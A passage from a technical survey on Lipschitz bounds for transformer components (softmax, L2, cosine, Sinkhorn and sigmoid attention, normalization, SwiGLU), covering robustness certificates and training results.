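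Language models that generate text mask their attention, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Castin and colleagues were the first to bound this version, and obtained the same formula with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1. The bound still grows like √n, because every token can attend to the first one. Many trained transformers do direct much of their attention to a few tokens, known as attention sinks.

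### How fast the constant grows on real text

Castin and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm of individual attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, which both use 768-dimensional tokens. They cut text from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens, ran each model, and recorded the inputs to the chosen layer. On this text, the norm grew roughly like n^(1/4). If that rate continued from 100 to 10,000 tokens, the norm would grow by a factor of about 3, compared with 10 for √n growth, but the experiments did not go beyond 100 tokens.

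They also fed the layers artificial tokens built from eigenvectors as above, and the norm grew like √n. For the two BERT models, these tokens were about as large as the real ones, so the worst case did not require unrealistically large tokens. For a randomly initialised GPT-2, however, they needed tokens of length 100, compared with 27.7 for real text, because smaller tokens gave slower growth.

Pretrained GPT-2 was an exception in the other direction, as its growth could be faster than √n on real text. Castin and colleagues traced this to its learned position encodings, which made the average token size depend on sequence length. The bound still holds, but R must cover the largest tokens at any length, and an average over short texts may be too small. In contrast, *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) found that the Jacobian norm of untrained attention with normalisation hardly depended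 on the number of tokens.

Part of the gap between typical and worst-case inputs arises because the softmax saturates. Castin and colleagues prove that if all tokens are scaled up by a common factor, then for almost every arrangement of tokens the local Lipschitz constant eventually falls to at most about ‖W_V‖√n, with no factor of R². This happens because each query ends up attending to a single token, and the variance under its attention weights vanishes faster than R² grows. A certificate cannot rely on this smaller bound because it must hold for every input in the ball, including exceptions such as the zero query.

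### Measuring the worst token removes the sequence length

The factor √n appears because the Euclidean norm adds up the changes in all tokens. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, measures the largest change in any one token instead. Under this worst-token norm, copying one value into every output counts only once, and the three terms above add up to

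‖W_V‖ · (1 + 2‖S‖R²).

Emadi's version replaces ‖S‖ with ‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√d, which is always at least as large. For ‖S‖R² = 100, the bound is 201 at any sequence length. Converting it back to the Euclidean norm can multiply it by √n, so the two kinds of bound are consistent.

*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) uses a similar norm and treats queries, keys and values as separate inputs. If none of them exceeds 1 in root-mean-square size, and the scores are dot products divided by d instead of √d, the output changes by at most the sum of the changes in the queries, keys and values.

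The worst-token norm is enough for many certificates. A classifier's answer is often computed from one token or from the average of all tokens, and neither can move more than the worst token does. The worst-token bound also covers an attacker who can change the whole input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, because no single token can then move by more than ε. The √n bound is needed only if the certificate must bound the combined change in all outputs.

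### Bounds that treat the tokens as a distribution

Castin and colleagues also give a Euclidean bound that does not contain n:

‖W_V‖ · (1 + 3‖S‖R²) · e^(2‖S‖R²).

Castin and colleagues obtain the bound from earlier calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues, which treat attention as a map between probability distributions. Unmasked attention ignores the order of its tokens, so a sequence of n tokens is equivalent to a distribution that gives each token a probability of 1/n. This description still makes sense as n goes to infinity. For masked attention, they add each token's position as an extra coordinate and obtain the same bound.

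The exponential makes this bound useful only for small ‖S‖R². If ‖S‖R² = 1, the bound is smaller than the sum of the three terms once there are more than about 200 tokens. That threshold rises to about 16,000 tokens if ‖S‖R² = 2 and about a million if it is 3. At ‖S‖R² = 100, the bound exceeds 10⁸⁹.

Any bound that covers every sequence length must grow exponentially in γR². Castin and colleagues prove that if n is about e^(2γR²), the Lipschitz constant can reach about γR²e^(γR²)/2. This happens when the input consists of one token and a huge group of identical tokens at a different point. They conclude that dividing an attention layer by the length-free bound, to make its Lipschitz constant at most 1, would greatly limit what it can compute on short sequences. If the length is fixed, as in most image models, dividing by the √n bound is more promising.

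Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, had already used distributions to bound attention on compact sets. They measure the distance between two inputs by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let G be the exponential of the score. Their bound is proportional to

(Lipschitz constant of G) · (diameter of the input set) / (smallest value of G).

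For dot-product scores on a ball, G ranges from e^(−‖S‖R²) to e^(‖S‖R²), so this expression can be of order ‖S‖R²e^(2‖S‖R²), the same exponential growth as in the bound of Castin and colleagues. The bound of Vuckovic and colleagues also has a factor of the token dimension, and they acknowledge that this dependence is probably not optimal.

Unlike a Jacobian, their distance can compare sequences of different lengths. Deleting one of n tokens moves a probability of 1/n by at most the diameter of the input set, so the distance is at most the diameter divided by n. For 1,000 tokens in a ball of radius 1, the distance is at most 0.002, and a single query's output changes by at most 0.002 times the Lipschitz bound.

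Vuckovic and colleagues suggest that this smoothness may explain why some language models ignore negation. One model predicted "dog" after both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of". They did not test this explanation, and their upper bound cannot establish it, because it allows large changes in the output whenever ‖S‖R² is large.

### Bounds that use the attention weights

The bounds on a ball assume the worst possible attention weights. Yudin and colleagues instead use the weights at a particular input. If X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens, their bound on the Jacobian norm is

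‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖S‖ · m),

where m is the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian among the n queries. The softmax constant of 1/2 shows that m never exceeds 1/2, and it can be much smaller. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights of a query, the norm for that query is at most

p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

This equals 1/2 for two equal weights, 1/n for n equal weights and about 0.03 for the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. On ImageNet photographs processed by ViT-L, a large vision transformer, the formula overestimated the true norm by 3.5% on average. The bound 2p₁(1 − p₁), which Nair also used, overestimated it by 85%.

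For the tokens 0, 10 and −10 with unit weights, Yudin and colleagues' bound is about 134, and the true Jacobian norm is about 67. The sum of the three terms is 275 for the whole ball of radius 10. On 5,000 ImageNet images with 196 tokens each, their bound was lower than earlier ones in every head and layer of ViT-L.

The bound's weakness is the factor ‖X‖², which can be as large as nR² if all tokens point in the same direction. The bound can then grow linearly with n, faster than √n, as Yudin and colleagues acknowledge. The gain from small m has to outweigh this growth, as it did in ViT-L.

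Concentrated attention lowers m, but if all queries concentrate on the same token, it also raises ‖P‖ towards √n. Evenly spread attention keeps ‖P‖ at 1 and lowers m to 1/n, but ‖X‖² can cancel the gain.

Emadi's analysis shows that moderate concentration of attention may not lower the worst-token bound at all. The bound's 2‖S‖R² term can be multiplied by a factor θ between 0 and 1, which depends on how evenly the weights can be split into two groups. If some group of tokens receives half of the total weight, θ = 1. The weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are uneven, but 0.4 + 0.1 is half, so θ is still 1. In general, θ is at least 1 − p₁², where p₁ is the largest weight, so a query has to put nearly all its weight on one token before θ becomes small.

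Emadi trained three language models with 774 million parameters and followed them through early training. The mean largest attention weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but in every sampled layer the median of a lower bound on θ stayed near 1. A minority of queries concentrated enough to lower their own bound. They do not lower the bound for the whole head, because that bound uses the head's least concentrated query.

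A bound computed from the attention weights at one input may not hold throughout a ball around it, because the weights change within the ball. One way to get a bound for the whole ball is to first bound how much the scores change. If each token can move by at most ε, each score changes by at most η = ‖S‖(2Rε + ε²), and each weight by a factor of at most e^(2η). With ‖S‖ = 1, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, that factor is about 1.5. If a query's weight on one token is 0.98 at the original input, it then stays at least 0.97 throughout the ball, and the norm of the query's softmax Jacobian stays below 0.06.

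### Training for a smaller local constant

Yudin and colleagues turned their formula into a training penalty called JaSMin. The basic version takes the logarithm of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) for the query where it is largest in each head, and sums the results over all heads and layers. This pushes attention towards either a single token or an even spread. Another version compares the formula with a similar one for the k-th largest weight, which favours an even spread over at least k tokens. This version does not work directly with masked attention, because the earliest tokens have fewer than k tokens to attend to.

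They fine-tuned ViT-B, a smaller vision transformer, and attacked it by changing every pixel by up to 2/255 or 4/255 of its range. The PGD attack follows the gradient for several steps, and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of attacks. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Dataset and training | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
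| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 91.05 | 27.47 | 13.11 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-100, basic JaSMin | 88.83 | 32.58 | 18.90 | 3.62 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin with k = 10 | 91.08 | 30.29 | 15.47 | 2.45 |
| Imagenette, no penalty | 98.00 | 45.02 | 15.13 | 6.86 |
| Imagenette, JaSMin with k = 30 | 97.07 | 48.18 | 20.67 | 10.62 |

The penalty improved accuracy under all the attacks in the table, and on CIFAR-100 the version with k = 10 did so without lowering ordinary accuracy. It also considerably reduced the Jacobian norm of the whole model on CIFAR-100, whereas a competing penalty on the weight matrices hardly changed the average. But the models still misclassified most images under the stronger attacks. On Imagenette, accuracy under a simpler one-step attack of size 2/255 fell from 70.12% to 68.67%. These results cover only particular attacks, so they don't guarantee that a stronger attack would fail.

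### Computing a bound for a given layer

The calculation for a trained attention layer has four steps.

1. **Choose the norm.** Use the worst-token norm if the rest of the network reads one token or an average, and the Euclidean norm if the combined change in all outputs matters. The same norm has to apply to every layer of the certificate, or each conversion adds its own factor.

2. **Find R after normalisation.** Layer normalisation rescales each token to a fixed size, multiplies its entries by learned numbers γ and adds a learned vector β. For tokens with D entries, R is at most √D · max|γ| + ‖β‖. With D = 768, γ = 1 and β = 0, this gives 27.7. It covers every possible input, unlike an R measured on sample texts. The normalisation layer has a Lipschitz constant of its own, which multiplies the bound for attention.

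3. **Choose a bound by n and R.** Compute ‖S‖ from the product W_QᵀW_K, because multiplying the separate norms of W_Q and W_K can give a much larger number. For the worst-token norm, use ‖W_V‖(1 + 2‖S‖R²). For the Euclidean norm, use the sum of the three terms with c = n, unless ‖S‖R² is below about 3 and the sequences are long enough for the length-free bound to be smaller. If the certificate covers only a small ball around one input, also try the bound that uses the attention weights.

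4. **Search for a large Jacobian norm.** Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by J and then by its transpose gives the square of the Euclidean norm of J at one input, without storing the whole matrix. For 100 tokens with 768 entries, J has 76,800 rows and as many columns. Castin and colleagues found that gradient ascent over inputs gave poor results, so the search should also include structured inputs, such as a zero query among widely spread tokens and the eigenvector arrangement above.

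For a head with ‖W_V‖ = 1, ‖S‖ = 0.1, R² = 768 and 512 tokens, for example, the worst-token bound is about 155, the Euclidean bound about 1,840, and the length-free bound about 10⁶⁹. If the search finds a Euclidean norm of 900, the true constant is between 900 and 1,840, and a better formula could at most roughly halve the bound. If the search finds only 20, either the bound is loose or the search missed the worst input, and the certificate still has to use 1,840. A value above 1,840 would mean that the calculation is wrong or the search left the ball.

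## Making attention Lipschitz on all inputs

The attention bounds so far hold only if every token stays within a known distance R of zero. To get a bound for all inputs, we have to change how the layer computes its scores or weights, or limit how large its factors can get.

The tokens 0, R and −R, with all weight matrices equal to 1, give a quick test of any such change. In ordinary attention, the first output changes 2R²/3 + 1/3 times as fast as the first token. The table gives the corresponding rate for each variant in this section. "Normalized" means that a number x becomes x/√(x² + ε).

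| Variant | Slope at R = 10 | Slope at R = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dot-product attention | 67 | 6,667 |
| Scores passed through a soft cap | 67 | 6,667 |
| Sigmoid instead of softmax, with bias −log 3 | 38 | 3,750 |
| Queries and keys normalized, ε = 10⁻⁵ | about 2,100 | about 21,000 |
| Queries, keys and values normalized, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 316 | 316 |
| Tokens normalized before attention, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 316 | 316 |
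| Tokens normalized before attention, ε = 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Squared distances instead of dot products | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the slope keeps growing with R, there is no global Lipschitz constant. The last four variants still need a proof, because a slope that levels off in one example does not prove that such a constant exists.

### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product of query and key by a negative squared distance:

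s_ij = −‖q_i − k_j‖² / √d.

They also use the same matrix for queries and keys, W_K = W_Q. Every token is then at distance zero from its own key, so its score for itself is 0, the highest possible score. A token at squared distance z² (after dividing by √d) gets a weight of at most e^(−z²), which shrinks much faster than z² grows. The keys and values are still unbounded, but a distant token has almost no influence. The SiLU activation function is Lipschitz for a similar reason.

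The proof bounds the average squared distance from a token to all the tokens, weighted by attention. This average is largest when the other n − 1 tokens are all equally far away, and its maximum c solves

c · e^(c+1) = n − 1.

For 100 tokens c is about 2.6, for 1,000 it is 4.4, and for a million it is 10.5. A single head then has these bounds:

```
∞-norm:   (4c + 1/√d) · ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_Qᵀ‖ · ‖W_V‖
2-norm:   √n · (4c + 1)/√d · ‖W_Q‖² · ‖W_V‖
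```

The first bound grows like log n and the second like √n · log n. With n = 1,000 tokens and d = 64, they multiply the weight norms by about 18 and 74. The proof also requires the head to multiply its result by W_QᵀW_Q/√d, which does little harm because the value matrix that follows is unconstrained.

The bound fails if W_Q and W_K are not tied. Suppose tokens are single numbers, W_K = 1 and W_Q = 2, and the two tokens are a and 3a. The first token's query is 2a, which is equally far from both keys, so both get a weight of 1/2 however large a is. The slope of the first output with respect to the first token is 3a² + 1/2, which is 300.5 for a = 10 and grows without limit as a increases. Kim and colleagues prove that the slope is also unbounded whenever W_K has full rank and differs from W_Q.

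For the same reason, every token must be able to attend to itself. Text-generating models use masks that allow this, so the bound covers them, but it does not cover attention from one sequence to another, where a query has no key of its own.

Kim and colleagues tested the bounds by searching for inputs with a large Jacobian norm, using sequences of n = 100 to 1,000 one-dimensional tokens. In the ∞-norm, the largest norms they found grew at nearly the same rate as the bound. In the 2-norm, they seemed to grow only like log n, so either the bound's √n factor is larger than necessary or the search missed the worst inputs.

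### What L2 attention costs

If f is a contraction, repeating x ← y − f(x) inverts the layer y = x + f(x). Kim and colleagues made L2 attention a contraction by dividing it by its ∞-norm bound. When they tried the same iteration with ordinary attention, it failed to recover inputs with one token at zero.

They then trained transformers to predict the next character on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The table gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on test data (lower is better) with a fixed learning rate.

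| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 1.061 | 1.017 | Training fails | Training fails |
| L2, tied weights | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.027 |
| L2, tied and contractive | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.060 | 1.029 |

L2 attention with tied weights therefore needs only a few more layers to roughly match dot-product attention, and it trains at depths where dot-product attention fails. Making it a contraction requires about twice as many layers for a similar result. Widening the shared matrix to restore the parameter count did not help, so the loss from tying does not come from having fewer parameters. Using distances without tying the weights barely reduced accuracy, but that version has no global Lipschitz bound.

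Computation time is a minor concern. One epoch with five layers took 110 seconds for dot-product attention, 108 for tied L2 attention and 127 for the contractive version.

### Normalization layers

Most transformers already normalize tokens before attention. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ is their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by √(r² + ε), where r is the root mean square of the entries. Both then multiply by a learned gain. This limits the size of the tokens for every input, so multiplying the local attention bound by the normalization layer's Lipschitz constant gives a global Lipschitz bound for the two together.

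That constant can be large. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) recounts from earlier work that it is gain/√ε in the 2-norm for both layers. With a gain of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, it is about 316. If ε = 0, no finite constant exists, because the slope grows without limit as a token's entries approach each other (LayerNorm) or zero (RMSNorm).

The last section's example head, with ‖W_V‖ = 1, ‖S‖ = 0.1 and R² = 768, had a worst-token bound of about 155. Putting an RMSNorm layer in front of it raises the bound to about 49,000. Much of this increase reflects the actual slope, which can exceed 16,000 when one token is near zero, where the normalization is steepest, and two others lie far away in opposite directions.

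A larger ε reduces the Lipschitz constant. Pethick sets ε to the square of the gain, which makes RMSNorm 1-Lipschitz. This weakens normalization, because a token whose root mean square is well below the gain passes through almost unchanged. Another of his layers, also 1-Lipschitz, leaves tokens unchanged up to a chosen size, beyond which the output size levels off smoothly.

A certificate for a small ball around a given input can avoid most of the factor of 316 without changing ε. At a token with standard deviation σ, the slope of LayerNorm (with gain 1) is at most 1/√(σ² + ε). Moving a token with D entries by a distance ρ lowers its standard deviation by at most ρ/√D. For D = 768, σ = 1 and ρ = 1, the slope therefore stays below 1.04 throughout the ball.

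In the ∞-norm, the constant of LayerNorm also depends on D. Kim and colleagues prove a bound of about D · gain/√ε and conjecture a maximum for one term that would remove the growth with D. The conjecture is false. A token with one entry of 1, 45 entries of 0.1 and 55 of −0.1 exceeds the conjectured maximum almost threefold. However, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality improves the proved bound to

(2 + (1 + √D)/2) · gain/√ε.

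For D = 768, the factor in front of gain/√ε falls from 768 to about 16.

### Normalizing queries, keys and values

Normalization can also take place inside the attention layer. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides every query, key and value by its own length, again with a small ε under the square root. The score is then τ times the cosine of the angle between query and key, and a factor ν scales the output.

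Queries, keys and values all need a bound if they come from the same tokens, because each multiplies a change in at least one of the others. If only two are bounded, a change can still be multiplied by the unbounded third.

QK normalization, a common technique in large models, normalizes only the queries and keys. It bounds the scores, but the values can still grow, so the slope in the three-token example is proportional to R instead of R². Until R reaches about 316, QK normalization makes attention steeper near a zero query than the ordinary layer, because normalizing the query multiplies small changes by up to 316. If a normalization layer also bounds the tokens, the values are bounded and the combination is globally Lipschitz.

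The published bound for cosine attention is very loose. For n tokens, Qi and colleagues give the 2-norm bound

2ν/√ε · [n(n − 1)τ‖W_K‖ + (n − 1)τ‖W_Q‖ + n‖W_V‖].

Nair roughly halves the bound by using the exact softmax constant. He describes normalizing only the queries and keys, but the bound holds only if the values are normalized too.

Splitting the change into value, query and key terms, as in the last section, gives a much smaller bound. No normalized vector is longer than 1, so the 2-norm constant is at most

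ν/√ε · [√n‖W_V‖ + τ‖W_Q‖ + √n · τ‖W_K‖].

With 100 tokens and all other factors equal to 1, the bound of Qi and colleagues is about 20,200/√ε, Nair's is 10,300/√ε, and this one is 21/√ε. In the worst-token norm, the √n factors disappear and this last bound becomes 3/√ε. It is still proportional to 1/√ε, so a larger ε is again the most direct way to reduce it.

Qi and colleagues tested cosine attention in image classifiers on ImageNet. Over 100 epochs without a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start, cosine attention reached 81.6% accuracy and L2 attention 81.3%, while dot-product attention diverged. After 300 epochs, their small model reached 83.5%, compared with 82.7% for CSwin, the design it builds on. The small model also had extra convolution layers, which added 0.9 points in the shorter runs, so the comparison does not show that cosine attention improves accuracy, but it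 gives no sign that it lowers accuracy either.

The same paper bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network at the start of training. If each of M blocks scales its output by 1/M before adding it to its input, the network's constant is at most (1 + κ/M)^M ≤ e^κ, where κ is the largest constant of any block before scaling. This bound is useful only for small κ, since κ = 100 gives about 10⁴³. It also stops holding during training unless something limits the weights and scaling factors.

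### Keeping scores small during training

Developers of large language models often limit attention scores because very large ones can destabilise training. Google's Gemma 2 models (2024) use soft-capping, which replaces a score s with 50 · tanh(s/50). Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) uses QK-Clip, which scales down a head's query and key matrices whenever its largest score in training exceeds 100.

Neither makes attention Lipschitz on all inputs. The soft cap bounds every score, but attention is steepest at a zero query, where every score is zero and the cap has slope 1. In the three-token example, attention's slope at that point is the same with and without the cap. The cap does guarantee that no weight in a row is more than e^100 times another, but that bound is too weak to help.

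QK-Clip changes only the weights, so the trained layer is still ordinary dot-product attention, but with a smaller ‖S‖. This proportionally reduces the query and key terms of the local bound. The threshold applies to scores that occurred in training, and other inputs can produce larger ones. A certificate should therefore use ‖S‖ computed from the final weights, not the threshold.

### Doubly stochastic attention

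The factor √n in the Euclidean bounds appears because many queries can attend to the same token. Sinkhorn attention prevents this by taking the exponentials of the scores and alternately rescaling the rows and columns until every row and column sums to 1. The resulting matrix is doubly stochastic, so it is a weighted average of permutation matrices and its operator norm is exactly 1.

Pethick bounds a block that first normalizes its tokens with a 1-Lipschitz layer and scales its scores to lie between −B and B. For any number of tokens, the 2-norm constant is at most

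(1 + 2B · e^(4B)) · ‖W_V‖ · ‖W_O‖,

where W_O is the output matrix. This is about 110 times the weight norms for B = 1 and almost 5 billion times for B = 5.

A small B limits how selective attention can be. By the same proof, no attention weight can exceed e^(4B)/(n − 1 + e^(4B)), which is about 5% for B = 1 and n = 1,000 tokens. Allowing a weight of 1/2 at that length requires B of at least 1.73, which raises the Lipschitz bound to about 3,450. The Lipschitz bound does not depend on n for a fixed B, but it grows slightly faster than n if B increases enough to keep a weight of 1/2 possible.

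The exponential is avoidable. A small change in the scores changes each weight P_ij by P_ij · e_ij, where e_ij is the change in the score plus a correction for its row and one for its column. These corrections keep all the sums at 1. They amount to a least-squares fit with weights P_ij, so they cannot increase the sum of P_ij · e_ij² over all pairs. Since every row and column sums to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the query and key terms to B‖W_V‖ each, which gives

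(1 + 2B) · ‖W_V‖ · ‖W_O‖.

The factor falls from 110 to 3 for B = 1, and from about 3,450 to 4.5 for B = 1.73. In the notation of the last section, the resulting bound before the output matrix is ‖W_V‖(1 + 2‖S‖R²). This is the same as the worst-token bound for softmax attention, but in the Euclidean norm.

Sinkhorn attention also cannot work with the mask of a text-generating model. The first token may attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1. Each column must also sum to 1, so no later token can attend to the first. The same then applies to the second token and to each one after it, so every token attends only to itself. Both bounds also assume exact Sinkhorn weights, but software stops after a finite number of rounds. Pethick's synthetic test of certified radii uses a block without attention, so it does not measure how much accuracy Sinkhorn attention loses.

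### Sigmoid attention

Another way to change the weights is to apply a sigmoid to each score separately, so that the weights no longer sum to 1. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, add a bias of −log n to each score to keep the total weight from growing with the sequence length. If σ_max and σ′_max are the largest value and slope of the sigmoid over the scores of a given input, they bound the Jacobian norm at that input by

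‖W_V‖ · (n·σ_max + 2n·σ′_max · ‖S‖ · mean of ‖x_j‖²).

The Lipschitz bound for sigmoid attention depends on the average squared size of the tokens instead of the largest, so one huge token in a long sequence raises the bound less. The bound is still local. With the tokens 0, R and −R, the slope is 0.375R² + 0.25, which grows without limit as R grows, so the tokens must still be bounded when a sigmoid replaces the softmax.

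Ramapuram and colleagues contrast the R² growth of their bound for sigmoid attention with the exponential growth that Castin and colleagues proved for softmax attention. The comparison is uneven because softmax attention reaches exponential growth only on exponentially long sequences, and for a fixed length its bound also grows like R². If the length is unlimited, the sigmoid bound grows exponentially too, because n·σ_max can be as large as e^(‖S‖R²).

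For a fixed length, sigmoid attention can be much more sensitive than softmax attention. With ‖W_V‖ = 1, ‖S‖R² = 100 and 1,000 tokens, the bound on the whole ball is about 51,000 for sigmoid and 3,290 for softmax. Part of this gap reflects a real difference in sensitivity. If all 1,000 tokens are equal and score 100 with each other, every sigmoid weight is almost 1, so each output is about 1,000 times the token. Moving all the tokens together then moves the outputs about 1,000 times as far, while softmax attention would move them the same distance as the tokens.

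The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 at every score, so it cannot cause the instability of softmax attention. The large slopes come from the products around it. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), which applies sigmoid attention to models of single-cell data, instead attributes the instability partly to a Lipschitz bound for the softmax that grows exponentially with the largest score.

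Sigmoid attention has no global Lipschitz bound, but there are good practical reasons to use it. Ramapuram and colleagues found that it matched softmax attention on language, vision and speech tasks, provided they kept the attention outputs from getting too large early in training. Their implementation made the attention computation 17% faster at inference on an H100 processor, and whole models about 8% faster.

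### Whether a global bound is necessary

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, argue that restricting attention to bounded inputs is not a significant limitation in practice. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and some bound R always covers them. Image pixels also have a fixed range, and normalization layers bound the tokens deeper in the network.

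Kim and colleagues had objected that a finite constant can exist without anyone knowing how large it is. The constant depends on the input range, and each layer's inputs lie in a different set that depends on the weights of earlier layers. Passing every layer's input through a sigmoid would give all the layers the same input range, but gradients could vanish where the sigmoids level off.

How small the Lipschitz constant must be depends on its use. Meyer and colleagues prove that a transformer can take only a limited amount of information from a prompt, however long the prompt is, and any finite constant is enough for their proof. An invertible layer needs a constant below 1. In Pethick's work, a model applies the same block repeatedly and mixes the original input back in at each step. If the input makes up half of the mix, his convergence guarantee requires the block's constant to be below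 2.

For a robustness certificate, the size of the bound matters more than whether it is global. Twelve layers with a local bound of 155 each give a product of about 10²⁶, which is too large to be useful. A global bound for L2 attention can also be too large if the weight norms are large. A bound computed only over a small ball around one input can be much lower, because the tokens' standard deviations and attention weights cannot change much inside the ball.

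Global bounds are worth their drawbacks when the inputs are not known in advance, as in a layer that has to be invertible everywhere or a block that runs on its own output for many steps. If a model already normalizes its tokens with a positive ε, there is less need to choose between local and global bounds, because the normalization layer turns the local bound into a global one. The remaining problem is the factor gain/√ε, which the designer can choose before training.

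## Bounding SwiGLU layers, gated attention and state-space models

A normalization layer limits the size of the tokens that enter an attention layer, so the two layers together are Lipschitz. Most other layers in current large models need the same limit on their inputs, because they also multiply two functions of the token.

Transformers alternate attention with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Many recent models use the SwiGLU form of this layer, which computes

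W_o [SiLU(W_g z) ∘ W_v z]

for a token z. SiLU, the function u·σ(u), has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.1, but SwiGLU multiplies it by a second linear map of the same token, and neither factor is bounded.

In this respect SwiGLU is worse than the original gated linear unit, σ(u)·v, which needs a bound only on v. In SiLU(u)·v, the slope with respect to v is SiLU(u), which is close to u for large positive u. At u = 1,000, a small change in v therefore changes the output by about 1,000 times that amount, even if v stays between −1 and 1. If u and v are equal, the output is u²σ(u), whose slope is about 20 at u = 10 and 200 at u = 100.

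### The bound for SwiGLU, and why it contains row norms

Pethick derives a bound from the Jacobian, which the product rule splits into two parts:

```
J(z) = W_o [ diag(SiLU′(W_g z) ∘ W_v z) · W_g  +  diag(SiLU(W_g z)) · W_v ]
```

A diagonal matrix stretches each entry by its own amount, so its operator norm is its largest absolute entry. If r_g and r_v are the row norms of W_g and W_v, then, as in a bilinear layer, no entry of W_g z exceeds r_g‖z‖ in size and no entry of W_v z exceeds r_v‖z‖. Since |SiLU(u)| is at most |u|, this gives

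‖J(z)‖ ≤ ‖W_o‖ · (1.1 · r_v‖W_g‖ + r_g‖W_v‖) · ‖z‖.

The bound grows linearly with the token, so a normalization layer has to limit ‖z‖. Multiplying the longest possible normalized token by the steepest slope of the normalization would be valid but too cautious. Suppose a token with D entries has root mean square t before an RMSNorm layer with gain 1. The layer's output has length √D·t/√(t² + ε), and its slope is 1/√(t² + ε). The product of these two, √D·t/(t² + ε), is largest at t = √ε, which gives

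Lipschitz constant ≤ √D/(2√ε) · ‖W_o‖ · (1.1 · r_v‖W_g‖ + r_g‖W_v‖).

A gain other than 1 multiplies the bound by its square. Pethick sets ε to the square of the gain, so the first factor becomes √D·gain/2. If D = 4,096 and the gain, matrix norms and row norms are all 1, the bound is about 67. With the more usual ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 21,000, but only tokens very close to zero can produce slopes that large. At a token with a root mean square of 1, the slope is at most about 134.

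The row norm of a matrix never exceeds its spectral norm, and for a tall matrix it can be much smaller. Suppose W_g has 4D rows, all equally long, and preserves the length of every token. The squared row lengths then add up to D, so each row has length 1/2. If W_v has the same properties, using row norms halves the bound. If both matrices are square and preserve lengths, every row has length 1, so using row norms doesn't lower the bound.

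Other ways of splitting the products give other valid bounds, and a certificate can use the smallest. One of Pethick's alternatives replaces the expression in brackets by 2.1 · r_g‖W_v‖, and another by 2.1 · r_v‖W_g‖. If r_g is 0.1 and the other three norms are 1, the original expression equals 1.2 and the first alternative equals 0.21.

Squared ReLU, max(0, u)², has no separate gate, but it multiplies ReLU(u) by itself, so its slope is 2u for positive u. Pethick's bound for a layer W₂ReLU(W₁z + b)² after his normalization is

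2‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ · (√D·gain/2 · r₁ + largest positive entry of b),

where r₁ is the row norm of W₁. The bias matters here because a positive bias moves the unit to a steeper part of the curve. With D = 4,096, no bias and all other constants equal to 1, the bound is 64, almost the same as for SwiGLU. Replacing SwiGLU by squared ReLU therefore does not remove the need for normalization. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares the two in models with up to 30 billion parameters and finds a gap in training loss that grows to 1%, with SwiGLU up to 5% slower to train.

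### What a row-norm constraint adds

For a fixed bound, the matrices should satisfy both a spectral-norm and a row-norm limit. On a synthetic task with ten classes, Pethick tested whether this works better than a spectral limit alone. A fixed random SwiGLU teacher network labelled random 64-entry inputs, and a network of the same shape, with 256 hidden units, learned to reproduce the labels. Each method had the same limit on the product of row norm and spectral norm. He then computed the certified radius of each test input from the trained weights and the lead of the winning class.

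At 70% accuracy, the median certified radius was 0.00475 with both limits and 0.00397 with the spectral limit alone. The highest accuracy also rose, from 77.1% to 79.3%. A limit on individual weights, trained with the optimizer Adam, gave a radius of 0.00252.

The advantage depends on the teacher using all its hidden units. When only 8 of the 256 were active, the two kinds of limit gave nearly equal radii. The radii are tiny compared with a typical input, which has length 8. The experiment shows that the row norm tightens the certificate, but not that the certified radii are large enough to be useful.

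A further test, with a tight limit and a wider teacher, explains the advantage. Widening the student from 256 to 1,024 hidden units left its accuracy at about 55% under the spectral limit alone, but raised it from 68% to 73% when the row norm was also limited. Spreading a fixed spectral norm over more units shortens every row, so each hidden activation shrinks. The joint limit allows a larger spectral norm in exchange for shorter rows. When Pethick loosened the limit sixteenfold, the spectral method also benefited from the extra width.

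He also based an optimizer, Sparrow, on this argument. It extends Muon, which makes all the singular values of each weight update equal, by also limiting the rows of the updates to W_g and W_v. On a four-layer model trained on Shakespeare's text, Sparrow reached a lower validation loss than Muon in all ten runs, by 0.013 on average, and matched Muon's final loss in 1,220 steps instead of 1,302. With twice the step size, the average improvement was 0.020. A competing optimizer, Aurora, improved the loss by 0.017 at that step size but took twice as long to compute each update.

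These language models have no Lipschitz guarantee, because Pethick limited the updates but not the weights. The result is evidence that row norms are useful in training at a very small scale. He did not measure whether the models became less sensitive to their inputs.

### Outliers and clamping in large models

Row norms also limit the size of SwiGLU's hidden activations. For normalized tokens of length up to R, no activation can exceed r_g · r_v · R², so doubling both row norms quadruples this bound.

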